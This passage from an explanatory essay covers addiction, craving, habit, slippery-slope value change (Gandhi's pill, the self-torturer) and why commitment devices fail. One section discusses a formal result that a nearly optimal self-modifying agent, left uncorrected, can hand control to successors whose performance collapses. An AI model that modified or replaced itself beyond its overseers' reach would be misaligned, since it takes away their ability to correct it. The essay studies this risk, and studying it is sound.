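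This explains relapse after detoxification better than the older view that addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal. It also means that correctly predicting "I won't enjoy it" may not help much, because the pull doesn't depend on expected enjoyment. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) proposes that a cue's pull combines what the person has learned about it with the state of their brain when they encounter it again. A stressful week could then make a familiar bar much more tempting, even if the person has had no new experience of drinking there.

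Robinson and Berridge describe a laboratory study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. This is good evidence that people can work for a drug without knowing that they prefer it. It is weaker evidence that a drug can override a decision to abstain, since the users weren't trying to abstain.

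### A learning signal that prediction can't cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) offers a different account, in which a drug interferes with learning. He starts from temporal-difference learning, in which an agent learns how much future reward to expect from each situation. After every step, the agent compares what it got with what it expected, and the difference is the prediction error, δ. A positive error raises the learned value of the preceding situation. Once the prediction is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

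Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish adds a term D for the part of the signal that comes from the drug's chemistry:

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

R is the ordinary reward, V is the learned value of a situation, γᵈ discounts for the delay d, and η sets how fast the agent learns. Because of the "max", the error after a dose never falls below D, however well the agent predicted the reward.

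Suppose R is 1, D is 0.2 and η is 0.5, with no discounting and nothing of value following the dose. The table compares a natural reward with a drug that gives the same ordinary reward. Both start with a learned value of 0.

| Times taken | Natural reward: error | Natural reward: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
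| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 50 | about 0 | about 1 | 0.2 | 5.75 |

In the model, the drug's value rises by 0.1 with each dose from the fourth on, although the dose is no more rewarding than before. By the 23rd dose, the drug is worth more to the agent than a natural reward with a value of 3. The agent chooses each option in proportion to its value, so when offered both, it picks the drug 28 percent of the time after four doses and 66 percent after fifty.

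The steady climb depends on the floor in the formula. If the drug only added 0.2 to the error, the value would settle at 1.2, where the negative error from expecting too much cancels the added 0.2. Redish thinks it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. In another simulation, he made dopamine 1 percent less effective with each dose, and the agent behaved similarly while all values stayed finite.

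The model predicts that a user should respond less and less to price as use continues, whereas Redish reads Becker and Murphy's theory as predicting that drug users respond to cost much as they do for other goods. The model also predicts that an effect called blocking should not occur with cocaine. If a rat has learned that a light signals food, and the experimenter adds a tone, the rat learns little about the tone because the food is no surprise. In the model, cocaine always produces a surprise, so rats should learn about the tone when cocaine replaces the food. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. Their result counts against the idea that cocaine produces a signal that prediction can never cancel, at least in this simple form, though a drug could still distort learning in some other way.

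Redish's agent also has no correct forecast for the drug to override, because its learned value is its only prediction of reward and that prediction is wrong. To represent a smoker who forecasts correctly but smokes anyway, a model needs a second way of evaluating the cigarette.

### Two controllers and one act

Model-based control means choosing an act by predicting its consequences. Model-free control means repeating acts that were rewarding before, using a stored value for each act without predicting what it will lead to. The stored value is quick to use but slow to change, because it normally changes only when the person performs the act and experiences the result.

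To distinguish habits from actions guided by a forecast, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness in a different cage. They then return the rat to the lever without delivering any food. A rat that predicts consequences should press less, and rats usually do after short training. After long training, they often keep pressing, even though they refuse the food when they get it. They have learned that the food is bad, but this hasn't changed the value they stored for pressing.

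A smoker who reads a scan of his lungs may be in the same position. The scan changes what he predicts, but the stored value of lighting up comes from thousands of cigarettes that each brought relief within seconds. The disease came decades later, too late to lower it. Suppose planning values the next cigarette at −5, habit values it at 4, and not smoking is worth 0. A common way to model the competition is to let w be the weight on planning:

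value of smoking = w × (−5) + (1 − w) × 4.

When w is 0.6, the total is −1.4 and he refuses, but when w is 0.3, the total is 1.3 and he smokes, even though he knows the same things in both cases. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain gives control to whichever system is less uncertain about its estimate, which would favour habit in familiar situations. Otto and colleagues found in 2013 that people rely less on planning when a second task distracts them.

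Robinson and Berridge retell a case of this kind that the psychologist Edwin Guthrie described. Guthrie had just eaten an apple and was explaining to a visitor that this was an excellent way to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking.

A forecast can sometimes change the stored value indirectly. People may rehearse an act in their imagination and learn from the imagined result. Experiments by Gershman, Markman and Otto suggest that a quiet pause helps, but knowing a fact doesn't guarantee this rehearsal.

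Habit may explain less of addiction than this suggests. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in five experiments, training people longer had failed to produce the rats' pattern. Robinson and Berridge also point out that persisting with an act after its reward has lost value could come from a strong urge as easily as from habit. Addicts also often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price in conditions that change daily, which would be hard to do by following a fixed routine.

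In those cases planning seems to serve the urge. The user predicts accurately which friend will lend him money and which street to avoid. He may also know what the drug will do to his family, but that knowledge has too little influence on his choice of goal. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes growing evidence that compulsion can come from excessive goal-directed behaviour.

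### Pills that create new urges

Drugs for Parkinson's disease are probably the closest thing medicine has to Gandhi's pill, apart from the violence. People with Parkinson's lose cells that produce dopamine, and doctors treat them with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often without any history of such problems.

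The DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. About 14 percent had at least one of these disorders and 5 percent had a gambling problem. Fleury and colleagues report overall rates for the disorders of 7.2 percent in patients on levodopa, 14 percent in those on agonists and 17.7 percent in those on both.

DOMINION examined patients at a single point in time, so the difference might partly reflect who gets which drug. Later work makes a causal effect much more likely. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed about 400 patients and estimated that roughly half of those who ever took an agonist developed such a disorder within five years, compared with about 12 percent of those who never took one. Many cases gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the agonist. Fleury and colleagues report that agonists have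 caused similar problems in people who took them for restless legs or a benign pituitary tumour, so Parkinson's disease isn't necessary, although it seems to raise the risk. Patients who develop the disorders tend to have been more drawn to novelty beforehand.

These cases show that changing dopamine signalling can give people powerful urges that their earlier values gave them no reason to have. They don't establish that people act on those urges despite a correct forecast. A patient who starts gambling may never have expected it, particularly if his doctor didn't warn him, and he may think each bet is a good idea when he places it. A patient who read the warning may have accepted the risk in exchange for being able to walk.

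### What craving does to prices

If craving works through "wanting", it should make the drug and things connected with it more attractive, but not other things. Researchers tested this in an auction with 29 people in methadone treatment for heroin addiction. Each participant rated snacks and consumer goods by how much they brought drug use to mind. The participants then bid up to $15 for items they had rated, knowing that one of their bids might count for real. They did this on two later days, one shortly after a methadone dose and one about 24 hours after the last dose.

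On average, the participants bid less for items that reminded them of drugs, as one might expect of people trying to recover. When their craving was higher, this reluctance shrank. Craving didn't raise their bids for unrelated items that they found just as desirable, and bad moods didn't have the same effect. Craving also had a larger effect when the researchers offered more of an item, which suggests that it multiplies the value of each unit.

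The sample was small, and the participants were not bidding for heroin. Still, the result distinguishes craving from a general taste for spending or treats. Craving changed the values behind the participants' bids, but they still typed in considered prices, so it seems less likely that craving simply turns off judgement.

Craving might also make people more impatient about everything, but the evidence is uneven. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, calculated 54 effects from 23 studies in which people or animals went without food, sleep, drugs or something else they needed. Some became more impatient, some less, and many hardly changed. The effects for opioids were large, between 0.42 and 1.72 standard deviations, but participants in those studies only imagined being deprived and chose between imaginary payments. Downey and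 colleagues also point out that researchers usually cite two experiments with large effects, including the one by Giordano, Bickel and Loewenstein, and may cite weaker results less often.

### The case that addiction is choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks talk of takeover is misleading. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that addicts take drugs for the same reason that people eat too often at a favourite Chinese restaurant. Each night the immediate reward looks best, but repeating the choice makes both the nights and life as a whole worse. He thinks addicts can stop by learning to evaluate the whole series of choices, not just tonight's. He replies to theories based on craving that "an urge is not an obligation" (quoted in Lewis's critical review of the book, *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*, 2011).

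Heyman counts an act as voluntary if it responds to its consequences, and he has strong evidence that drug use does. In a trial published in 1994, Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling, and gave half of them a voucher for each cocaine-free urine sample. The vouchers rose in value with each consecutive clean sample and could total about $1,000. In the voucher group, 75 percent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 percent of the other group. The longest stretch without cocaine averaged about 12 weeks in the voucher group and 6 in the other.

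Many addicts also stop for good. Using a large American survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that more than 80 percent of people who become dependent on nicotine, and nearly all who become dependent on cocaine, eventually stop being dependent. But half of the nicotine users took 26 years or longer. The survey also couldn't include people whose addiction had killed them.

The sociologist Lee Robins found that American soldiers recovered much faster. Nearly half of the enlisted men she studied had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted there. Only about 5 percent of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and about 12 percent within three years. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that heroin permanently removes a person's control.

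The low relapse rate among veterans who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam is easier to reconcile with theories about cues. The men had left behind the places, people and routines they associated with the drug, and had come home to a country where heroin was expensive and harder to get. Robins also found that about half of the formerly addicted men used narcotics again after returning. These theories have more trouble explaining why most of the men who did so didn't become addicted again, since this suggests that a single new dose evidently doesn't restart addiction.

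The vouchers' effect, too, has more than one possible explanation. In Redish's model, the choice always depends on the value of the alternative, so paying people to abstain should work, though less well the longer they have used. Present bias would also explain why vouchers help, since they arrive within days. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, patients could earn vouchers by deciding, in the cold mode, to avoid places where they might encounter cocaine. Many of these patients had presumably known for some time that cocaine threatened their jobs and marriages. If so, that knowledge alone hadn't been enough to stop them, but a modest, prompt payment helped a good deal.

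Lewis replies that Heyman is right about the urge but underrates how hard it is to resist "time after time". Craving and the brain activity that goes with it peak just before a dose and then fall, so the drug is most attractive just when a person has to refuse it. He describes a drinker who picks a route home that avoids every bar, recites his rules at each step, and still drinks that evening. But Lewis also rejects the choice between "disease" and "decision", because a brain process can make a decision harder without determining it.

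The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Robinson and Berridge accept that only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many users take drugs for ordinary reasons and could stop if they chose. Their theory is about a vulnerable group with intense urges. On the other side, *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends Bernheim and Rangel's model by letting past experience and expected consequences strengthen a person's control over the urge, so the forecast can again influence what the person does.

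### How much override is left

Evidence suggests that consequences can still affect whether cues and habits override the forecast. Redish cites laboratory studies in which people chose between cocaine and money, and took less cocaine when they were offered more money. The money affected their choices even with the drug within reach, so they weren't just avoiding its cues.

A weaker override fits much better. Suppose a former smoker has 100 urges in the first few weeks, each with an independent 2 percent risk of a lapse. On almost any occasion he will resist and look free to choose, and Heyman would be right that the urge does not oblige him to smoke. But his chance of at least one lapse is 87 percent. If payments for abstaining cut the risk to half a percent per urge, that chance falls to 39 percent. If nobody pays him, he could forecast these figures correctly, want to stay abstinent throughout,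 and still be more likely than not to smoke.

It is hard to say how many real lapses happen this way. Lighting a cigarette absent-mindedly is surely one example. But a user who has spent the afternoon getting hold of a drug has had many chances to act on his forecast, so more plausibly craving changed what he valued for those hours. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask people, just before they use, what they think is best. They have plenty of craving ratings from such moments but far fewer records of what people judged best.

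## When many small changes add up

Small changes in what an agent wants can add up, much as small risks of a lapse do, and the agent may approve of each change when it happens.

### A million dollars a pill

The blogger Scott Alexander adapted the story of Gandhi's pill to show this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse to become a killer for a million dollars. But suppose the pill on offer removes only 1 percent of his original reluctance to kill. With 99 percent left, he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He takes the pill, then gets the same offer again.

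Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, because 95 percent is the lowest level of reluctance to murder at which he can be sure of staying a pacifist. But after five pills he has already lost 5 percent of his reluctance, and he wouldn't much mind going down to 90. Alexander supposes that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to 5 points less reluctant than himself, but no more. Each version therefore sets out to take five more pills, and Gandhi eventually becomes a murderer, having collected a hundred million dollars.

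Each of these Gandhis correctly predicts how his next few pills will change his values, and he judges that change by his current values. His only mistake is in predicting what he will do once his values have changed.

A Gandhi who foresees the whole series knows that the first pill leads to the hundredth, so he refuses it. This keeps him safe, but he gives up five million dollars he could have had at very little risk. To get the money safely, he needs to fix a stopping point in advance. Alexander suggests that he swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95 percent Gandhi will still want to go on to 90, but he would lose his possessions if he did. This works only if he values them more than the five million dollars he would gain by going on. An oath may protect him less, because pills that erode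 his pacifism might also erode his respect for oaths.

The later Gandhis in this story are short-sighted, since each expects to stop after five more pills and doesn't. If they all reasoned as far ahead as possible, some would stop without any oath. A Gandhi with 5 percent of his reluctance left would take all the remaining pills, because he can accept a drop of 5 points. A Gandhi with 6 percent would refuse, because he would foresee that one pill would lead him to take the rest, and a drop of 6 points is too much for him. Gandhis with 7 to 11 percent could safely take a pill, because they would stop at 6 percent. A Gandhi with 12 percent would refuse, because he too would end up at 6 percent. The Gandhis would stop at every multiple of 6, so the original Gandhi would take four pills and stop at 96 percent. This works only if every version knows exactly how many pills there are and what all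 the later versions will tolerate, so a real person could hardly rely on it.

The series therefore traps a Gandhi who looks only a few pills ahead or relies on an oath he won't keep. It can also trap one who sees the whole series but makes slight errors when he chooses.

Alexander describes a similar trap for someone whose values stay the same but who has a present bias. This person is playing a computer game and plans to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same thing happens at 12:10, and the person is still playing at sunrise. Alexander advises treating the choice at midnight as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. Midnight is a good place to draw the line because it stands out, whereas someone who decides to stop at 12:10 could just as easily choose 12:20. Alexander calls such a line a Schelling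 fence, after the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on one option among many because it is conspicuous.

### The self-torturer

In one puzzle, a series of small steps leads to disaster without any present bias or change of values. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can try out various settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one for $10,000. He can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so the money always seems worth taking. But at setting 1,000, he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

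This man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function can represent these preferences, because a number can't rise at every step and end lower than it started. The theorem about realistic agents therefore doesn't apply to him. Philosophers disagree about whether he makes a mistake at some particular step.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same. Suppose the wearer keeps a record of how she feels at each setting. At setting 10, she might report no discomfort 82 percent of the time and slight discomfort 18 percent of the time, and at setting 11, 81 and 19 percent. If the records were identical for every pair of neighbours, they would also be identical for settings 0 and 1,000. They aren't,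 so the pain must increase somewhere, even if she never notices it when she moves up by one.

The puzzle survives in a weaker form, because a very slight increase in pain still seems trivial next to $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this by suggesting that people simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are similar. The wearer ignores the pain because it is nearly the same at both settings, and decides by the money. Doing this once does little harm, but over a thousand choices she ignores all of the pain. They suggest that she compare each setting with a distant one instead. She might find that moving from 0 to setting 11, with the money that comes with it, is as good as receiving $60,000 and staying at 0. She might also pay $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to setting 749. Valuing every setting this way puts them all in one consistent order.

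The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a shorter argument in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). If a hundred equal steps together aren't worth the money, then the average step isn't worth its share, so at least one step is a bad bargain on its own.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, explains why nobody can say which step it is. He compares the puzzle to the ancient one about which grain of sand turns a collection into a heap. In his numerical model, each turn of the dial adds money worth 5 units of value, while the total pain grows by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so the wearer should stop at 10. Real people don't have such precise preferences. For them, any setting within a range might be the best, and Elson advises stopping somewhere in that range.

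Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that every such series contains a bad step. They consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. He thinks a lifetime of smoking isn't worth getting cancer, but he always prefers to smoke the next cigarette. Every choice is the same, so smoking the next one never stops being worthwhile. They conclude that the pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice is. Someone with a vague goal, such as a fairly healthy life, may then refuse a cigarette for the sake of that goal, even if smoking it looks better on its own.

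Chappell's argument still seems to apply to this smoker. Suppose a cigarette gives him pleasure worth 1 and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disease that would do him 200,000 in harm. The expected harm is 2, so even the first cigarette is expected to do him more harm than good. When he asks what difference one cigarette could make, he is rounding 2 down to 0. Tenenbaum and Raffman could fairly reply that, by this reasoning, smoking a single cigarette in a lifetime is a mistake, which sounds too strict.

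Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with a man who never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and goes all the way to 1,000, since he hasn't broken any plan. White thinks we should judge the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to make, whether or not he made any.

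All of these philosophers agree that the man should stop well before 1,000. If Chappell and Elson are right, valuing each step correctly is enough to stop him, although he may not know exactly which setting is best. If Quinn is right, even if he valued every step correctly, he would still have to stick to a plan against his preference at the time. Gandhi would find it harder to stick to a plan, because his values would have changed since he made it.

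### One drink at a time

Psychologists have used the same kind of series to explain addiction. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argue in *Melioration* that choices spread over a long period can be predictably bad by a person's own standards. They use "melioration" to mean picking whichever option is better at the moment and giving too little weight to how the choice affects later options. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) calls these neglected effects "internalities" because they fall on the person's own future, unlike pollution from a factory, which harms other people.

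Heyman uses a model of the same form. The table gives a simple version with invented figures. Each drink in the past 30 evenings makes the present evening worse by 0.3, whether or not the person drinks again.

| Drinks in the past 30 evenings | Value of an evening with a drink | Value of an evening without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 |

Drinking is better than not drinking by 3 on any evening, so a person who looks only at tonight always drinks and ends up with evenings worth 3, while a person who never drinks has evenings worth 9. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, shows the same contrast with a guest who can accept or refuse a brandy on 30 occasions. The guest always accepts if he judges each brandy alone, but never does if he compares whole sets of 30 choices. In another of Heyman's examples, a person who judges each choice alone takes a drug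 about 80 percent of the time, although the best rate is about 18 percent.

In the example above, a careful forecast for one drink would work as well as comparing whole sets. Tonight's drink adds 3 to this evening and takes 0.3 from each of the next 30, for a total loss of 9. Someone who counted all those small losses would refuse even the first drink. Becker and Murphy's rational addict counts them, and drinks only if the pleasure outweighs them.

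Melioration can also make a bad habit more attractive as it does more damage. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a workaholic whose long hours spoil his relations with his family. Evenings at home become less pleasant, so work looks better by comparison and he works even more. He might have foreseen at the start that he would come to prefer the office, but he compares work and home only as they are now.

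An experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues review shows how strong this tendency can be. Seventeen people earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys, and had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The wait before the next press was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often they had chosen key 1 in their last ten presses. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, and pressing only key 1 earned 67 percent as much. None of the 17 found the best strategy, all but one chose key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40 percent chose key 1 at least nine times in ten.

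The experimenters hadn't told these people how the waits worked, so the result may show only that such effects are hard to discover. The 1993 experiments are more relevant to foresight, because explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly removed the tendency to melioration. At least some people seem to keep choosing what pays best now even after someone has explained why it is a mistake, though they may not have fully understood the explanation. The stakes were also small, at about $10 a session.

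### What a small error can cost

The self-torturer and the drinker both go wrong by treating a small loss as no loss. The theorem about realistic agents excludes such errors. Tětek and colleagues worked out what can happen to a self-modifying agent that almost, but not entirely, avoids them.

As in the theorem, the agent earns at most 1 unit of utility per step and has a constant discount factor γ. When it starts, the expected total from its plan is at most ε below the best possible total. After t steps, the expected total from then on can fall short of the best by as much as

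min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The reasoning is the same as in the proof for perfect optimisers, where a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. That amount can now be as large as ε instead of zero, so δ can reach ε/γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1−γ), is the discounted total for an agent that earns 1 at every step, and no agent can lose more than that.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent's maximum return from any point onwards is 100, and the bound grows about tenfold every 230 steps.

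| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 231 | 0.1 |
| 461 | 1 |
| 691 | 10 |
| 921 | 100 |

The loss passes 1 after about 460 steps and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 920. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. If γ is 0.9, the agent can lose everything after about 67 steps.

Tětek and colleagues give an example of an agent that does this badly. It hands over to a new policy at each step. The first 917 policies earn 1 per step and all later ones earn 0. At step 1, the collapse is so far away that it lowers the value of the plan by just under 0.01, which is within the permitted error. A Gandhi who discounted the future like this could start the series of pills even though he foresaw that the 917th would make him a murderer.

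A single error of 0.01 at the start is enough to produce this result, without hundreds of small errors piling up. An agent that can't modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best in every situation never loses more than 0.01 from any point onwards. Self-modification removes this protection because an agent can use its small margin of error to replace itself with successors that have no such limit.

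Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If it cares that little about distant events, it loses only 0.01 by its own values. But a designer may have added the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. The designer would then care as much about the collapse at step 918 as about one today.

### Why other errors don't grow

An agent that optimises perfectly, but with slightly wrong values, doesn't deteriorate in this way. It chooses successors that are best by those values, and they do the same, so the mistake stays the same size. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 2 of the possible 100, however long it runs. The loss is also constant for a perfect optimiser whose discount factor is too low. (This covers only constant discounting, so it doesn't help an agent with present bias.)

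Slightly wrong beliefs can cause very large losses from the beginning, though these losses don't grow either. Tětek and colleagues describe a world in which a single bad event ends all future utility. One action never causes the event and the other causes it 2 percent of the time, but the agent thinks each has a 1 percent risk. It therefore has no reason to prefer the safe action, and if it always picks the risky one, its expected utility is only about 33 out of a possible 100.

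### How likely the worst case is

Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent with these imperfections won't necessarily perform as badly as the bound allows. The agent that collapses after 917 steps has to pick a very unusual plan from all those within 0.01 of the best. Another agent with the same margin of error might occasionally make a slightly weak move and never get worse.

Estimating how an ordinary agent would do requires knowing how its errors are distributed. Tětek and colleagues did this for some other kinds of error. For example, they show that when mistakes of 0.01 in the utility function are random, an agent can still expect to lose 0.5 of the possible 100, a quarter of the worst-case loss. They have no such result for agents that choose imperfectly. They suspect that more realistic models would also show exponential decline over long periods, but leave this for future work.

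Their model also makes self-modification unusually dangerous, because it keeps the theorem's assumption that the agent has almost unlimited power to modify itself, and nobody corrects the agent. If someone restored the original program every hundred steps, the bound would never rise above 0.03. Tětek and colleagues also suggest that an agent that knew it was prone to error might be more reluctant to change itself, but they point out that this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about its own errors. How quickly real systems drift has to be measured, and researchers have begun to do this with language models.

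## Why binding oneself in advance often fails

An agent that foresees a lapse has an obvious remedy, which is to arrange things beforehand so that its later self can't lapse or won't want to. Ulysses did this with ropes, and Alexander's Gandhi could do it by leaving his valuables with a friend. For a commitment device of this kind to work, four things have to be true:

1. A suitable device exists.
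2. The agent wants to use it, while it still can.
3. The device is strong enough to change what the later self does.
4. The later self can't undo it or get round it.

The realistic agent in the theorem needs no commitment device, because it can pick a next policy that won't lapse. People have to rely on devices such as locked accounts, drugs that make a lapse unpleasant, and promises to friends. Someone who correctly foresees a lapse knows that they need a device, but may still choose one that is too weak or find a way out of it later.

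### A penalty set too low

Suppose resisting a temptation lowers an agent's utility by 10 at the time and raises it by 15 later. The agent has present bias, so it multiplies all later utility by β, and its true β is 0.5. In advance it wants to resist, because 15 is more than 10. When the moment comes, resisting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5 and giving in is worth 0, so it gives in.

The agent sees this coming and arranges a penalty P that it will have to pay later if it gives in. Present bias shrinks the penalty too, so at the moment of temptation giving in is worth −βP. The agent resists if 15β − 10 is at least −βP, which means

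P ≥ 10/β − 15.

With a β of 0.5, the penalty has to be at least 5 to deter the agent from giving in. But this agent is partly naive. It believes its β will be 0.6, calculates that a penalty of 1.67 would be enough, and sets it at 2 for safety. When the time comes, giving in is worth −1 and resisting is still worth −2.5, so the agent gives in and incurs the penalty, which leaves it worse off than if it had used no device.

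The next table shows the outcome for different beliefs, assuming the agent sets the smallest penalty it thinks will work. The last column adds up costs and benefits without discounting.

| Believed β (true β is 0.5) | Penalty chosen | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | Gives in | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | Gives in and pays | −1.67 |
| 0.55 | 3.18 | Gives in and pays | −3.18 |
| 0.51 | 4.61 | Gives in and pays | −4.61 |
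| 0.5 | 5 | Resists | +5 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, proved that this pattern is general. (In their model the penalty takes effect immediately, so a smaller one is enough, 2.5 in this example.) An agent picks the smallest penalty it believes will work, so if it underestimates its bias at all, the penalty is too small. As its self-knowledge improves, it loses more and more to penalties that fail, until its estimate is exactly right. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their bias can leave them worse off.

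The result holds only if lapses are all-or-nothing and the penalty is finely adjustable. If the only available penalty were 10, the agent that believes its β is 0.6 would take it and resist. If lapses came in degrees, a weak penalty might still cut six drinks to three. The agent also has to be certain of its wrong belief. Suppose it suspects that its β might be 0.5, and a penalty of 5 costs 0.5 more to arrange than one of 1.67. The stronger penalty is then worth having if the chance that β is 0.5 exceeds 7.5 percent, so a little self-doubt would keep this agent from lapsing. Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, in *Sophistication about Self-Control* (2024), found that people who know their self-control is limited generally have better health and wellbeing as a result, so most people probably don't end up at the bottom of the table.

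Even an agent that doubts itself has reason not to set an enormous penalty, because it may fail for innocent reasons. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that illness makes resisting impossible and the agent incurs the penalty anyway. A penalty of 5 then carries an expected loss of 0.5 and secures an expected gain of 4.5, so it is worthwhile. A penalty of 50 carries an expected loss of 5 and isn't worthwhile. The agent therefore has good reason to keep the penalty close to the minimum, where a small mistake about β does the most damage.

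Misjudging a craving has the same effect as misjudging β. An agent that knew its β was 0.5 but expected the disutility of resisting to be 8 instead of 10 would choose a penalty of 1. In the hot mode that Bernheim and Rangel describe, a person takes the drug whatever the consequences, so no penalty is large enough to stop them and only keeping the drug out of reach will help.

### Savers and smokers who staked their own money

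*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment in the Philippines that is close to the worked example. A bank offered half of a sample of 913 people, mostly on low incomes, a new account to save for a planned expense such as school fees. Clients promised to make fixed deposits, usually weekly, for three to six months. They also chose a penalty that the bank would give to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The minimum penalty was 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the savings goal, which was about a day's wage.

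Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 opened the account, and 63 of those (55 percent) defaulted. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest penalty. The offer still raised savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos, or about $10, because the clients who did not default saved a good deal.

Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. Emergencies such as illness or a lost job hit about 2.8 percent of the sample each week, so defaults caused by them should have occurred gradually. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a deposit after the opening one. John also found that people with present bias who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to sign up or, if they did, to choose higher penalties.

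That is what one would expect of partly naive savers, but the measure of self-knowledge was crude. It came from asking people how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant meals over two years, and how they would be tempted to spread them. John also considers other explanations, including overoptimism about income and persuasive marketers. There is strong evidence that many clients chose badly, but only suggestive evidence that they did so because they underestimated their present bias.

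Smokers on the same island did no better at keeping a contract. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered 781 smokers an account where they could deposit their cigarette money for six months. If a urine test found nicotine at the end, the bank gave the whole balance to charity. Only 83 people (11 percent) signed, and 66 percent of those failed. Those who failed had risked less, making 7 deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed.

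Yet the offer seems to have helped people quit. In a surprise test after a year, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom roughly 9 to 15 percent passed. It is less clear that the penalty was responsible. In the largest wave of the trial, 18 percent of signers passed, compared with 11 percent of those who declined the contract and 8.5 percent of the control group (counting anyone who missed the test as a smoker). Fewer than one in ten of those offered the contract signed it, so signers can account for only about 1 point of the 3-point gap between everyone offered the contract and the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the contract may have changed some people's behaviour. J-PAL, a research network that studies poverty, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and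 how much from the bank's deposit collectors, who visited most clients every week.

### Who wants to be bound

Most people in these two trials refused the device. An experiment at an American gym casts doubt on whether the people who accept such a device are the ones with foresight, even though a naive agent would refuse it because it sees no need for one.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment never pays more, so the only reason to choose it should be to push oneself to go. About half chose it. But the researchers also offered $80 only if members went fewer than 12 times, and 31 percent chose that. Of the people who had committed to going more, 43 percent also committed to going less.

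Nobody can need both a contract to visit more and a contract to visit less. Carrera and colleagues think that some people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, or just like saying yes to an offer. Members probably didn't misread the question, since those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the contract for more visits and less likely to meet the one for fewer. Easy money for people who rarely went doesn't explain the choice of the second contract either, since members who expected to go well over its limit were almost as likely to choose it.

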